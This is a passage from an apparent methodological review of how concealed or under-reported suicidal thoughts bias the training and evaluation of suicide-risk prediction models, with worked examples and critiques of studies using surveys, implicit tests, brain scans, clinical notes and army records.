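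This matters if a clinic acts on the predicted risk itself. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* argues that the threshold for acting should depend on the benefits of catching a true case and the consequences of each kind of mistake. Suppose a clinic decides on those grounds to call everyone with a risk of at least 10%. With *c* at 0.5, it will call only people whose true risk is at least 20%. A clinic that calls the 200 highest-scoring patients would still call the same people.

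In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have suicidal thoughts and 500 of them report those thoughts. A model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% flags 800 of the 1,000 patients with suicidal thoughts and 1,800 of the 9,000 without, or 2,600 in all. Half of the 800 reported their thoughts, so they are labelled 1. The table compares the model's true performance with what researchers would measure if they treated patients' answers as the truth.

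| Measure | True | Measured against the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Specificity | 7,200 of 9,000 (80%) | 7,300 of 9,500 (76.8%) |
| Positive predictive value | 800 of 2,600 (30.8%) | 400 of 2,600 (15.4%) |
| Unflagged people who have suicidal thoughts | 200 of 7,400 (2.7%) | 100 of 7,400 (1.4%) |

The measured sensitivity is right because the 500 people who disclosed are a random sample of the 1,000 who had suicidal thoughts. The measured positive predictive value is half the true value because 400 of the apparent false alarms are people who had suicidal thoughts but denied them. The last row errs in the other direction, making unflagged patients look safer than they are.

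The AUC, the chance that a random person labelled 1 outscores a random person labelled 0 (ties count as half), changes much less. Let α be the share of hidden positives among the people labelled 0. With probability α, the person labelled 0 has suicidal thoughts too. Because disclosure has nothing to do with the score, each of the two is then equally likely to score higher, so the chance is one half. With probability 1 − α, the person labelled 0 really has no suicidal thoughts, and the chance is the true AUC. Together,

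AUC(observed) = α/2 + (1 − α) × AUC(true).

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, prove the same result by adding up performance over all cut-offs. In the example, α is 500 ÷ 9,500, or 5.3%, so a true AUC of 0.80 is measured as 0.784. Half of the people with suicidal thoughts have the wrong label, but the AUC falls only slightly because these mislabelled people are a small part of the negatives.

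The AUC is also the figure researchers usually publish. *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, a 2020 review, covered 65 studies that used machine learning to classify people. Of these, 41 had an available AUC and only 6 had an available positive predictive value. A reader who sees only a respectable AUC therefore learns almost nothing about how many labels are missing.

Missing labels also change the apparent strength of risk factors. *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness* reports that missed diagnoses in health records weaken the estimated association between two conditions. Suppose that 40% of people with depression and 10% of people without it have suicidal thoughts, and that half of those with suicidal thoughts in each group disclose them. The labeled rates are then 20% and 5%. The rate is still four times as high among people with depression,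 but the odds ratio, which logistic regression estimates, falls from 6 to 4.75.

The ranking is guaranteed to be preserved only if the model is flexible enough to fit the shrunken risks and has enough labelled positives to learn from. The shrunken risks never exceed *c*, whereas an ordinary logistic curve climbs towards 100%. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives an upper limit on how far a model's AUC can fall below the best possible one. In the example, the hidden positives among the negatives raise that limit by only about 6%, but having 500 labelled positives instead of 1,000 nearly doubles it. So for a rare condition, constant under-reporting may do harm mainly by reducing the effective sample size.

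Menon and colleagues also show that a clinic can set one cut-off without knowing *c*. This rule flags everyone whose predicted risk is above the average for all patients. Under-reporting halves both the predictions and the average, so the clinic flags the same people as it would with full reporting. This cut-off minimises the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates. A clinic that considers a missed case much worse than an unnecessary call would want a different cut-off, and would need to know *c* to find it.

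### When disclosure rises with risk

In practice, *c* is unlikely to be constant. Kumar, Davis and colleagues point out in *PULSNAR* that milder cases are more likely to go undiagnosed in health records, so the recorded cases don't represent the unrecorded ones. The Dutch and Australian surveys of disclosure found a similar pattern for suicidal thoughts.

Bekker and Davis show that the ranking stays correct in this case too, as long as *c* depends only on a person's true risk and rises with it. Someone with a higher risk then also has a higher disclosure rate, so the product of the two is higher. But the model overestimates the differences between people. Suppose people with a past attempt are truly twice as likely as others to have suicidal thoughts. At the disclosure rates in the Australian survey (77% with a past attempt and 47% without), a model would put them at 3.3 times the risk of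 others (2 × 77 ÷ 47).

If people at higher risk disclose less, the model can rank them below people at lower risk. Someone with a 30% risk and a 20% disclosure rate gets a prediction of 6%, while someone with a 10% risk and a 70% disclosure rate gets 7%. Spears and colleagues found that the American teenagers who disclosed least tended to have more frequent suicidal thoughts, which suggests that this could happen in some populations.

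### When groups disclose at different rates

Uneven under-reporting does the most harm when it depends on something other than risk. Suppose two groups of 5,000 patients are equally likely to have suicidal thoughts but not equally likely to report them, and the only useful information the model has about each patient is their group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have suicidal thoughts | 500 (10%) | 500 (10%) |
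| Disclosure rate | 60% | 20% |
| Labelled 1 | 300 | 100 |
| Risk the model learns | 6% | 2% |
| Flagged at a 5% threshold | 5,000 | 0 |

The clinic follows up everyone in group A and nobody in group B, so it misses all 500 people in group B who have suicidal thoughts. They are half of everyone with suicidal thoughts, so the true sensitivity is 50%. Sensitivity measured against the self-report labels is 75%, because 300 of the 400 people labelled 1 are in group A.

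Testing the model on new patients would not reveal the problem. If the new patients answer the same question in the same clinics, about 6% of group A and 2% of group B will say "yes", as the model predicted. The model would look perfectly calibrated overall and within each group, and a larger test would only make the match closer.

The measured AUC is misleading as well. Both groups have the same true risk, so the model's scores are useless for finding people with suicidal thoughts and its true AUC is 0.5. But its measured AUC is 0.63, because 75% of the people labelled 1 are in group A, compared with 49% of the people labelled 0. Uneven under-reporting can therefore raise the AUC, whereas constant under-reporting lowers a useful model's AUC towards 0.5. The formula for the observed AUC doesn't apply here because people who disclose tend to have higher scores than people who don't.

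In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) found the same pattern in simulated data. A model trained on a label with a group bias was equally well calibrated for both groups on that label, but not on the true outcome. They also used a synthetic copy of US health insurance data to examine a model that predicts medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in these data have lower spending than equally ill White patients. When the model did not use race, Black patients had lower spending but more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Adding race evened out spending at the score where patients were considered for extra care, but widened the gap in chronic illness. Anyone who checked only spending would have thought the change made the model fairer.

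The same thing can happen in the two-group example. If the developer removes the group variable, the model predicts 4% for everyone. That is still too low, but it is the same for both groups, as it should be. Compared with the answers, the model would seem to underestimate risk in group A, where 6% say "yes", and overestimate it in group B, where 2% do. A developer who corrected this apparent error would return the predictions to 6% and 2%.

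Removing the group variable only helps if the other inputs don't reveal who is in which group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested this with medical images. For each of eleven pairings of an image dataset with a characteristic such as age, sex or race, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained models to detect disease, and tested them on correct labels. The AUC for recognising the group from an image ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where this AUC was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy, because the model applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to both groups. As the groups became easier to recognise, the model became less accurate for the mislabelled group.

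In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated a disease that doctors detected later in one group than in another. If both groups had been tested equally often, the under-tested group would have had 1.34 diagnoses for every one that a standard model predicted. Leaving out the group variable reduced this only to 1.30, partly because another input was correlated with group membership. Medical records probably also reveal a lot about group membership, for example through postcodes and prescriptions.

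Inputs other than group membership can also do harm. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding an input can improve predictions of a biased label while worsening predictions of the true outcome. In its main example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Yet a model that uses area to predict arrests gives that person the higher risk.

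Earlier "yes" answers could have the same effect. Suppose patients report 80% of their suicidal episodes at a welcoming clinic and 40% at an intimidating one. Two earlier "yes" answers would then suggest roughly 2.5 episodes for a patient at the welcoming clinic and 5 for a patient at the other. A model trained on later answers may still rate the patient at the welcoming clinic as higher risk, because people there say "yes" more readily. According to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, developers should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it goes up with the label and down with the true outcome, or the reverse. Developers have to make assumptions about the true outcome to apply this rule, because the data contain only the label.

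### Why low risk and low disclosure look the same

Suppose 2% of a group say they have suicidal thoughts. The records would be the same if 2% had them and all said so, if 4% had them and half said so, or if 10% had them and a fifth said so. More generally, if *s*(*x*) is the share of people with record *x* who say "yes", any disclosure rate between *s*(*x*) and 1 fits the data, with a true risk of *s*(*x*) divided by that rate. Based on the answers alone, the true risk could be anywhere from *s*(*x*) to 100%.

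This is a problem of missing information, so neither a larger sample nor a better algorithm can solve it. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, call recovering the true risk from such data "clearly impossible in general". They show that it becomes possible if risk and disclosure both follow logistic curves, the S-shaped curves of logistic regression. Even then, the data can't show which curve is risk and which is disclosure, because the labels depend only on the product of the two. The approach also requires the curves to have exactly the assumed shape, and there is no strong reason to expect that decisions about whether to admit suicidal thoughts follow it.

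The most direct way to decide between these explanations is to compare the disclosures with a confidential survey. If the survey found suicidal thoughts in 10% of both groups, and people answered it honestly, the disclosure rates would be 60% in group A and 20% in group B.

Researchers can also check a subsample more thoroughly. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* did this for hepatitis C and estimated that diagnosis codes caught 74% of true cases in White patients and 93% in non-White patients. These figures are much less certain than they look, because the analysis was a demonstration that multiplied the size of the checked sample by 100. Hepatitis C also has a blood test. For suicidal thoughts, researchers would have to use a careful, confidential interview instead, and some people would still hide their thoughts.

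Shanmugam and Pierson recover part of the missing information by assuming that people with the same symptoms have the same risk whatever their group, and that disclosure varies only between groups. If, among people with the same symptoms, 6% of group A and 2% of group B say "yes", then group A's disclosure rate must be three times group B's. The rates could be 60% and 20% or 90% and 30%, so the absolute risk is still unknown. But the unknown factor cancels when researchers compare the groups, so they can estimate how much more common the condition is in one group than in the other.

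When the method is applied to suicidal thoughts, its weak point is its reliance on recorded symptoms, which often come from the same questionnaire as the answers about suicidal thoughts. If people in group B also play down their hopelessness and poor sleep, they are worse off than people in group A with the same recorded symptoms, and the method will underestimate how common suicidal thoughts are in group B. Shanmugam and Pierson recommend checking whether a model without their assumptions fits the data better. A better fit would show that something is wrong, but an equally good fit wouldn't prove that the assumptions hold.

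Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use records of when doctors tested patients and how advanced the disease was at diagnosis. If a group has few tests and mostly late diagnoses, doctors are probably missing early cases, whereas a group with many negative tests probably has a low risk. In their simulation, using these records brought the ratio of actual to predicted diagnoses in the under-tested group from 1.34 to 1.02. When the simulated tests missed 5% to 10% of the cases among those tested, the ratio fell only to 1.20.

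They then applied the method to kidney disease in 123,460 people in the UK. Among people without diabetes, whom doctors tested far less often, the ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.01. This result is weaker evidence than the simulation because the "actual" diagnoses included some that the method had filled in.

The method would be hard to use for suicidal thoughts. It assumes that the disease never improves and that a test shows its true stage, but suicidal thoughts come and go, and the test is a question that people can answer falsely. Records of who was asked could still help researchers separate patients who said "no" from patients nobody asked.

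### False "yes" answers

If a share *f*(*x*) of the people without suicidal thoughts say "yes" by mistake, the label equation becomes

P(*S*=1 | *x*) = *c*(*x*) × P(*Y*=1 | *x*) + *f*(*x*) × P(*Y*=0 | *x*).

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) analyse this general form in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. If *c* and *f* are the same for everyone and *c* is larger than *f*, the ranking stays the same. With *c* at 0.5 and *f* at 2%, the model overestimates true risks below about 4% and underestimates those above. It predicts 2% for someone with no risk and 26% for someone with a 50% risk.

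When a condition is rare, even a small rate of false "yes" answers can do more damage to the AUC than widespread concealment. In the example with 10,000 patients, 2% of the 9,000 people without suicidal thoughts is 180, so 180 of the 680 people labelled 1 (26%) don't have them. If β is that share, the 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues gives

AUC(observed) = (α + β)/2 + (1 − α − β) × AUC(true).

A true AUC of 0.80 now appears as 0.70, whereas concealment by half of the people with suicidal thoughts had lowered it by less than 0.02. The 2% is only an illustration. If 9% of "yes" answers were mistaken (β = 9%), roughly the share in Millner and colleagues' online survey, the AUC would appear as 0.76.

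False "no" and false "yes" answers can cancel out in the totals. If 1,000 people in a sample of 10,000 had suicidal thoughts, but 500 of them hid it and 500 people without such thoughts said "yes" by mistake, the labels would still show the correct rate of 10%, although half of the 1 labels would be wrong. So a plausible overall rate is not evidence that the individual labels are right.

### Concealment in an input

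Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people have suicidal thoughts, but only 500 of them say "yes" on a clinic form. A model is trained with the form as its only input and with labels that correctly record who has suicidal thoughts. Among the 9,500 people who say "no", 500 have suicidal thoughts, so the model learns a risk of 5.3% for them. That is the group's correct average risk, but the model can't distinguish those 500 from the rest. Concealment makes the model less useful, lowering its AUC to 0.75, but doesn't bias its predictions.

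The predictions become wrong if people's willingness to disclose changes after training. If patients learned that a "yes" leads to a phone call and only 200 of the 1,000 still said yes, the risk after a "no" would rise to 8.2% (800 of 9,800), but the model would still predict 5.3%.

The distortion is worse when people conceal their thoughts in both the input and the label, as could have happened in Kim and colleagues' study of college students. If the label is now a second questionnaire and the same 500 people hide their thoughts on both, everyone who said "yes" on the first form is labelled 1 and everyone who said "no" is labelled 0. The model then predicts zero risk after a "no", and its measured sensitivity, specificity and AUC are all perfect, although its true sensitivity is 50% and its true AUC is still 0.75.

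In the label equation, this is the extreme case of uneven under-reporting, with a disclosure rate of 100% after an earlier "yes" and 0% after an earlier "no". If people instead had a 50% chance of disclosing each time, regardless of their earlier answer, only half of those who said "yes" on the first form would say it again on the second, and the measured sensitivity would be 50%. The model therefore appears more accurate the more consistently people hide their suicidal thoughts.

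## Models trained on admitted suicidal thoughts

Several research teams have built models that they hope will find people who have suicidal thoughts but deny them. The models use information such as habits, reaction times or brain activity instead of a direct answer. But the teams trained and tested the models on people who had admitted their suicidal thoughts, so nobody knows how well the models work on people who hide such thoughts.

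### Questions that don't mention suicide

*Indirect, machine learning-based suicide risk screening* (Rus Prelog, Rojnic Kuzman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that screens for suicidal ideation without questions about suicidal thoughts, mood or psychiatric history. Its inputs are age, gender, household size, recent changes in habits, ways of coping with stress, and satisfaction with money, housing and relationships. The team trained a logistic regression model on 2,989 adults in Slovenia and tested it on 2,364 adults in Croatia, where its AUC was 0.80 (0.83 for men, 0.79 for women and 0.77 for people aged 32 or under). Few models of suicidal ideation have passed a test in another country. The Slovenian researchers had already validated an earlier version in 2025 on 1,199 new respondents and found little loss of accuracy.

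The labels came from the same online survey. Participants also completed the Suicidal Ideation Attributes Scale, whose first question is how often they have had suicidal thoughts in the past month. Anyone who answered "never" skipped the other four questions and scored zero, and the team labelled every score above zero as ideation. One false "never" therefore made someone a hidden positive. The team didn't report in the methods section whether the survey was anonymous. In the first wave of Slovenian data, 9.7% of 1,790 people reported recent ideation (Rus Prelog, Matić and colleagues, 2024, *A Pilot Predictive Model for Indirect Assessment of Suicidal Ideation*).

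The 2026 paper says that indirect screening performs as well as direct questions or better. These data can't show that, because the label is the answer to a direct question. That question would match the label perfectly, so no other method could beat it.

The test also can't show how the model performs on people who answered falsely. Suppose 1,000 people have suicidal thoughts, 500 of them admit it, and the model flags 400 of those 500. Its measured sensitivity is 80%. It might flag all of the other 500 or none of them, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If people who hide suicidal thoughts answer the indirect questions like people who admit them, the true sensitivity is 80%. If they answer like people without suicidal thoughts, and the model flags 20% of people in that group, the true sensitivity is 50%.

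People may answer questions about housing or stress honestly even when they hide suicidal thoughts, because those questions carry less stigma. But someone who is guarded about suicide may also be guarded about an unhappy relationship, especially on the same form. The team did not test the model on anyone known to have concealed suicidal thoughts, so it is hard to say which is more likely.

*Predicting suicidal ideation from depression screening data* takes a similar approach with the PHQ-9, using the other eight items to predict the answer to item 9 in 44,922 US adults. The best model had a precision-recall AUC of 0.37, roughly its average positive predictive value across cut-offs. It met the researchers' standard for screening, which requires 80% sensitivity but allows up to half of the people who report no ideation to be flagged. The stated motive is that brief screening often misses suicidal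 ideation. But when such a model correctly flags someone who falsely answered "not at all", the evaluation counts it as an error.

### Phone surveys and wristbands

Models built on momentary surveys use many answers from each person. Bozzay, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying momentary suicidal ideation using machine learning in patients at high-risk*, followed 257 psychiatric inpatients for three weeks. Their models classified whether suicidal ideation was present, how long it lasted and how intense it was. Models that combined phone answers with baseline questionnaires did better than models that used either alone. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* describes another phone study, which surveyed young adults from sexual and gender minorities twice a day for 25 days and reached an AUC of about 0.80 for short-term ideation.

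Both studies used the participants' own reports as labels. Participants in such studies sometimes understate their suicidal thoughts, and neither study is known to have tested its models on people who did so.

In *Ecological Momentary Assessments and Passive Sensing*, Czyz, King and colleagues (2023) also collected data that don't depend on participants' honesty. For eight weeks after an emergency department visit, 102 young adults answered four phone surveys a day and wore a sensor wristband. Their survey answers predicted the next day's suicidal ideation well. Models that used the wristband data did poorly, even when they also included the survey answers.

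The wristband may have recorded little that relates to suicidal thoughts. But the comparison also favours the surveys. If a participant hid both distress and suicidal thoughts, a model based on the survey answers would predict no suicidal thoughts, which would match the label. A sensor model that detected the distress and predicted suicidal thoughts would be marked wrong.

### Implicit association tests

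An implicit association test measures how quickly people pair words, such as words about death with words about themselves. It doesn't ask them to disclose anything. Medvedeva, Enikolopov and colleagues (2026) used one in *Implicit attitudes toward death and associations with suicide risk in women* because, they argue, people at risk are often unable or unwilling to talk about suicide.

In the largest comparison here, implicit tests did little or nothing to improve predictions of who reported wanting to harm themselves. *How do explicit, implicit, and sociodemographic measures relate to concurrent suicidal ideation?* (Freichel, Kahveci and O'Shea) tested 6,855 people online. Its best model was 83% accurate at predicting whether participants reported a current desire to harm themselves. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many reported such a desire, since if 80% did not,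 a model that always predicted "no" would be 80% accurate. The most useful inputs were mood, past suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and participants' own statements about how they associated themselves with self-harm or suicide.

This result is evidence against using implicit tests to predict what people will admit. It is weaker evidence about people who conceal suicidal thoughts, because the label was again an explicit report. If someone falsely denied a wish to die but had a worrying reaction-time score, the analysis would have treated the score as an error. Freichel and colleagues recommend testing whether implicit measures predict later suicidal behaviour.

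*Emotion Dysregulation, Impulsivity, and Implicit Cognition in Adolescent with Self-Injurious Thoughts* followed 38 adolescents for six months and found that neither of two implicit tests significantly predicted self-injurious thoughts and behaviour. The study recorded only one suicide attempt and 11 reports of ideation, so it could have missed a real effect.

### Brain scans

In 2017, Just, Pan and colleagues reported in *Machine learning of neural representations of suicide and emotion concepts* that they could distinguish 17 young people with suicidal ideation from 17 controls with 91% accuracy. Participants thought about words such as "death" and "praise" while a functional MRI scanner recorded their brain activity. The team trained a model on 33 of the 34 people, had it classify the one left out, and repeated this for each person.

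That procedure is fair only if the model is designed without data from the person left out. The final model used 6 of 30 words and 5 of about 25 brain regions. Verstynen and Körding (2021) concluded in *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI* that the team must have chosen these using data from all 34 people. There are 593,775 ways to choose 6 words from 30, so some choices are likely to separate the groups well by luck in such a small sample. Verstynen and Körding reran the analysis with different choices.

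| Words and regions in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The 6 words and 5 regions from the 2017 paper | 91% |
| The 6 words, all regions | 65% |
| All words, the 5 regions | 59% |
| All words, all regions | 41% |
| Words and regions from a new selection procedure | 32% |

Only the version with all words and all regions uses inputs that were not selected for how well they separate the two groups. It classified about 14 of the 34 people correctly, which is no better than guessing.

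Just, Pan and colleagues withdrew the paper from *Nature Human Behaviour* in a *Retraction Note* (2023). According to the notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), the method overestimated accuracy because the inputs were "tuned to that particular dataset". Körding had emailed the team about the problem in April 2020.

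The group's larger study, *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026), compared 89 young adults who had suicidal ideation with 65 who had no history of mental illness. *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (Dolan, 2026) reports an accuracy of 57% to 61%. Putting all 154 people in the ideation group would be right 58% of the time (89 ÷ 154), so the scan added almost nothing unless the published figure already allows for the unequal groups. The team excluded another 77 people whose minds had wandered during the 25-minute task.

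Just told Dolan that the method might work even if a person doesn't disclose suicidal thoughts. The study didn't test this, because the researchers already knew which participants had such thoughts. It also had no comparison group of people who were depressed but not suicidal, so part of what the scan detected could be depression.

Evidence from a wider population is also discouraging. *Multimodal Neuroimaging of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, a study of US school-age children, found no distinct brain signature of these thoughts and behaviors, whether the labels came from the children or their caregivers. The precision-recall AUC was at most 0.10, and measures other than brain scans did no better.

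### What a valid test would need

To show that a model can find people who hide suicidal thoughts, researchers need to test it on people known to have hidden them, such as patients who say "no" on a clinic form and "yes" on a confidential survey the same day. The model's inputs should come from the clinic, where patients had a reason to be guarded, and the confidential answers should serve only as test labels.

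The researchers would then compare how often the model flags these patients with how often it flags patients who said "no" both times. If the rates are about the same, the model can't detect concealment, even if its AUC is high. The second group should include some patients who are depressed or under stress, because otherwise a model that only detects distress would pass the test.

A sample of 1,700 to 2,900 people would be enough to find about 100 who concealed suicidal thoughts, if 34 to 58 people in 1,000 do so, as Anestis and Green's National Guard figures suggest. If the model flagged 60 of those 100, the margin of error on that 60% would be about 10 percentage points. The 100 would still exclude people who also hid their thoughts on the confidential survey.

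### The people a model flags wrongly

Without such a test, some researchers have examined the people a model flags despite a negative label. Haghish and Czajkowski (2023), in *Reconsidering False Positives in Machine Learning Binary Classification Models of Suicidal Behavior*, argue that these people are a real risk group and not just errors. They suggest that some may attempt suicide later and others may have refused to report an earlier attempt. Their model used survey answers from 173,663 Norwegian adolescents to predict reported suicide attempts rather than ideation. The table shows the results for the adolescents they kept for testing.

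| Reported an attempt | Flagged by the model | Psychological distress | Self-harm without suicidal intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.4% | 95.2% |
| No | Yes | 55.3% | 65.2% |
| Yes | No | 20.0% | 80.8% |
| No | No | 4.2% | 9.9% |

The adolescents whom the model flagged "wrongly" had levels of distress close to those of the adolescents it flagged correctly. This is weak evidence because the distress measure combines answers about depression and anxiety, and a model that relies on such answers will flag distressed people whether or not they have attempted suicide. Haghish and Czajkowski also found that raising the cut-off made the two flagged groups more alike, but this is expected when both groups consist only of people with high scores.

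The self-harm figures are more informative because the researchers kept self-harm out of the model. Among adolescents who reported no attempt, those the model wrongly flagged reported self-harm far more often than those it didn't flag. But the wrongly flagged adolescents reported it less often than those who had disclosed an attempt and whom the model missed.

These figures are compatible with a lot of concealment or none. If adolescents who hid an attempt reported self-harm as often as the correctly flagged group (95.2%), and the rest of the wrongly flagged group reported it as rarely as adolescents with neither a flag nor a reported attempt (9.9%), then 65% of the wrongly flagged group hid an attempt. The same figures could arise without any concealment if the whole group were troubled adolescents who had never attempted suicide and 65.2% of them harmed themselves. The 9.9% assumption is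 implausible, since distressed adolescents probably harm themselves more often than others. But someone who hides an attempt may hide self-harm as well.

Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, checked what later happened to such adolescents, using a 1992 survey of 11,369 Norwegian adolescents and a 1994 survey of many of the same people. Among those who had reported no attempt in 1992, those the model flagged were more likely than the rest to report one in 1994. The ratio was 2.96 with a cut-off at 60% specificity and 7.22 at 97.5%.

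This supports the claim that the flagged adolescents were at higher risk, but it doesn't show whether they had been hiding anything. Both surveys asked, "Have you ever tried to take your own life". A first "yes" in 1994 could refer to a new attempt, or to one from before 1992 that the adolescent now felt able to report. Asking when the attempt happened would have helped distinguish these cases.

Many of the flagged adolescents also weren't hiding suicidal thoughts. As the cut-off rose, the suicidal thoughts they reported became more similar to those of adolescents who had disclosed an attempt. A school or clinic could have found the adolescents who reported such thoughts by reading their answers, without a model.

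Haghish and colleagues propose giving models credit for flagging such people, as long as they are clinically relevant. This makes sense for a prevention programme, because a distressed teenager may benefit from help with or without a past attempt. But it is a risky way to measure accuracy, because if researchers count every distressed person as a success, a model that detects only distress will look like a good detector of suicide risk. The ratios don't give the absolute risk either. If 2% of the unflagged adolescents later reported a first attempt, a ratio of 7.22 would mean that about 14% of the wrongly flagged did.

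### Labels from clinical notes

Researchers can also take labels from what clinicians wrote. *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (Edgcomb, 2026) reports on 3,828 children's mental health visits to emergency departments. Two trained annotators read the records and decided whether each visit involved suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour or self-harm. Child psychiatrists settled disagreements. A model that used only diagnosis codes and the recorded reason for the visit had an AUC of 0.865 against these labels. Adding the rest of the structured record and a language model's scores for the notes raised the AUC to 0.977.

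The improvement was greatest for some of the children for whom codes were least accurate. For Hispanic boys aged 6 to 12, the AUC rose from 0.684 to about 0.965. Much of what the codes missed therefore seems to be recoverable from the rest of the record.

The two annotators agreed on 96.5% of visits (kappa 0.93), but this shows only that they read the records in the same way. The annotators and the model used the same notes, so they could not find suicidal thoughts that nobody had noticed or written down.

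*Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examines how such labels come about in ScAN, a public set of annotations on 12,759 notes from a Boston hospital. One annotator labelled the notes, and a physician independently reviewed 330 of them (2.6%). The dataset includes only hospital stays with diagnosis codes related to suicide or overdose, so it leaves out patients whose suicidal thoughts or behaviour never led to such a code.

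Passages with the same label can also record different things. Of the passages labelled as showing suicidal ideation, 27.8% were near words such as "history of" or "previous", so some may describe past thoughts rather than current ones. A stricter method, which checks whether such a word applies to the passage, gave 12.5%. Of the passages labelled as showing no ideation, 65.2% were near a negative word such as "no" or "denies". Many of these labels probably reflect a patient's denial recorded in the notes, so they depend indirectly on self-report.

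Annotators used the label "unsure" when they couldn't tell whether an act of self-harm was a suicide attempt. A companion model then merged "unsure" with "negative", so real attempts could have been labeled negative. Garg and colleagues recommend keeping the categories separate, using several annotators, and adding sources that patients write themselves. They didn't train any models, so they can't say how much these choices affect accuracy. Patients could also conceal suicidal thoughts when they write.

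Unlike a questionnaire, notes can include what a parent or an earlier clinician reported, so an annotator can sometimes label a patient as positive despite a denial. But this works only if someone knew about the suicidal thoughts. Suppose 100 children come to hospital with suicidal thoughts, 60 tell someone, staff write down what 54 of them said, and 30 get a code. Experts who read every note perfectly would raise the count from 30 to 54. They would still miss the 40 who told nobody, unless someone else had noticed and staff had written it down.

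## Models trained on recorded attempts and deaths

A developer can train a model to predict suicide attempts or deaths found in medical and death records, rather than use self-report labels. A patient's answer about suicidal thoughts is then only an input, as in the model from Goklish and colleagues, so a false "no" doesn't make the label wrong.

The label equation still applies, but the chance that an attempt is recorded replaces the disclosure rate. That chance depends less on honesty about suicidal thoughts, because someone badly hurt usually needs treatment whatever they say. But the records still miss an attempt if the person never seeks care or if staff record it as an accident.

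Training on recorded attempts also changes what the model predicts. In the data from Simon and colleagues, more than 99% of the questionnaires reporting thoughts of death or self-harm were not followed by a recorded attempt in the next 30 days. A model trained on attempts treats those patients as negatives, although many of them would benefit from help.

Attempts and deaths are also rare. In the health records used in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, an attempt followed 0.65% of mental health specialty visits within 90 days, and a death followed 0.023%. Ten thousand such visits would yield about 65 positive labels for attempts and two for deaths.

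### Soldiers who denied suicidal thoughts

In *Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers*, Naifeh, Edwards and colleagues (2025) predicted attempts, fatal or not, in the six months after a soldier's annual assessment. They used 1,042,796 assessments of 452,473 soldiers from 2014 to 2019. The assessment, a questionnaire usually followed by a visit to a health care provider, includes questions about suicide risk. Soldiers who had denied being suicidal made 95% of the attempts.

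Some of these answers may have been true when the soldiers gave them, as with denials before a death. But 99.8% of soldiers denied suicidal thoughts, according to Mason (2025) in *USU Study Leverages Machine Learning to Improve Suicide Risk Detection in Soldiers*. It is hard to believe that so few soldiers have such thoughts, since 5.1% reported suicidal ideation on the anonymous survey in Vannoy's study, although that study covered only two army posts and used different questions.

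The 0.2% of soldiers who said "yes" made about 5% of the attempts, so their risk was roughly 26 times that of the others. But so few soldiers said "yes" that the question was nearly useless for screening.

Naifeh and colleagues' preferred model is a LASSO regression, which drops inputs that add little to the prediction. It uses soldiers' health care history, demographic details and service records. Its AUC was 0.794. The quarter of soldiers with the highest predicted risk made 69.5% of the attempts, so their risk was nearly seven times that of the rest. Mason reports that adding aptitude test scores and information about the areas where soldiers lived before enlisting did not significantly improve the predictions.

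The average gap between the model's predicted risk and the observed risk was 0.0001, which suggests very good calibration, but this gap is bound to be small when attempts are rare. If 1 in 1,000 soldiers attempted suicide within six months, a model that predicted zero risk for everyone would have an average gap of only 0.001. At that rate, about 1 in 360 soldiers in the top quarter of predicted risk would make an attempt, so the model would suit an inexpensive, low-risk form of help better than an intensive one.

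An undated poster by Paine, Maggio and colleagues, *A Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Soldiers in the U.S. Army General Population*, describes similar models that predict attempts and deaths over two years. A randomised trial at Fort Hood in Texas is using this approach to recruit high-risk soldiers. The poster presents the approach as a way to identify them without relying on disclosure.

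These models still depend partly on what people have disclosed. Psychiatric history was the most important type of input, and much of it is in the records because the soldier once told a clinician about a problem. A soldier who has hidden every problem would have a clean record and probably a low score. Cruz, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) examined this question in about 27 million outpatient visits and stated their conclusion in the title, *Machine Learning Prediction of Suicide Risk Does Not Identify Patients Without Traditional Risk Factors*. A model based on records can therefore help when someone denies suicidal thoughts today but has disclosed other problems in the past, though it can do much less for someone who has never disclosed anything.

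### A second set of questions for people who say "no"

Bernecker and colleagues developed a model for soldiers who denied suicidal thoughts. Their sample was 27,501 soldiers who had answered a confidential survey and agreed to let researchers link it to their army records. Of these, 23,854 (86.8%) said they had never wished to be dead or thought of killing themselves. (The paper's abstract gives 70%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Over up to 45 months of follow-up, 243 of the soldiers had a recorded attempt, and 168 of those (67.5% after weighting) had denied ever having suicidal thoughts.

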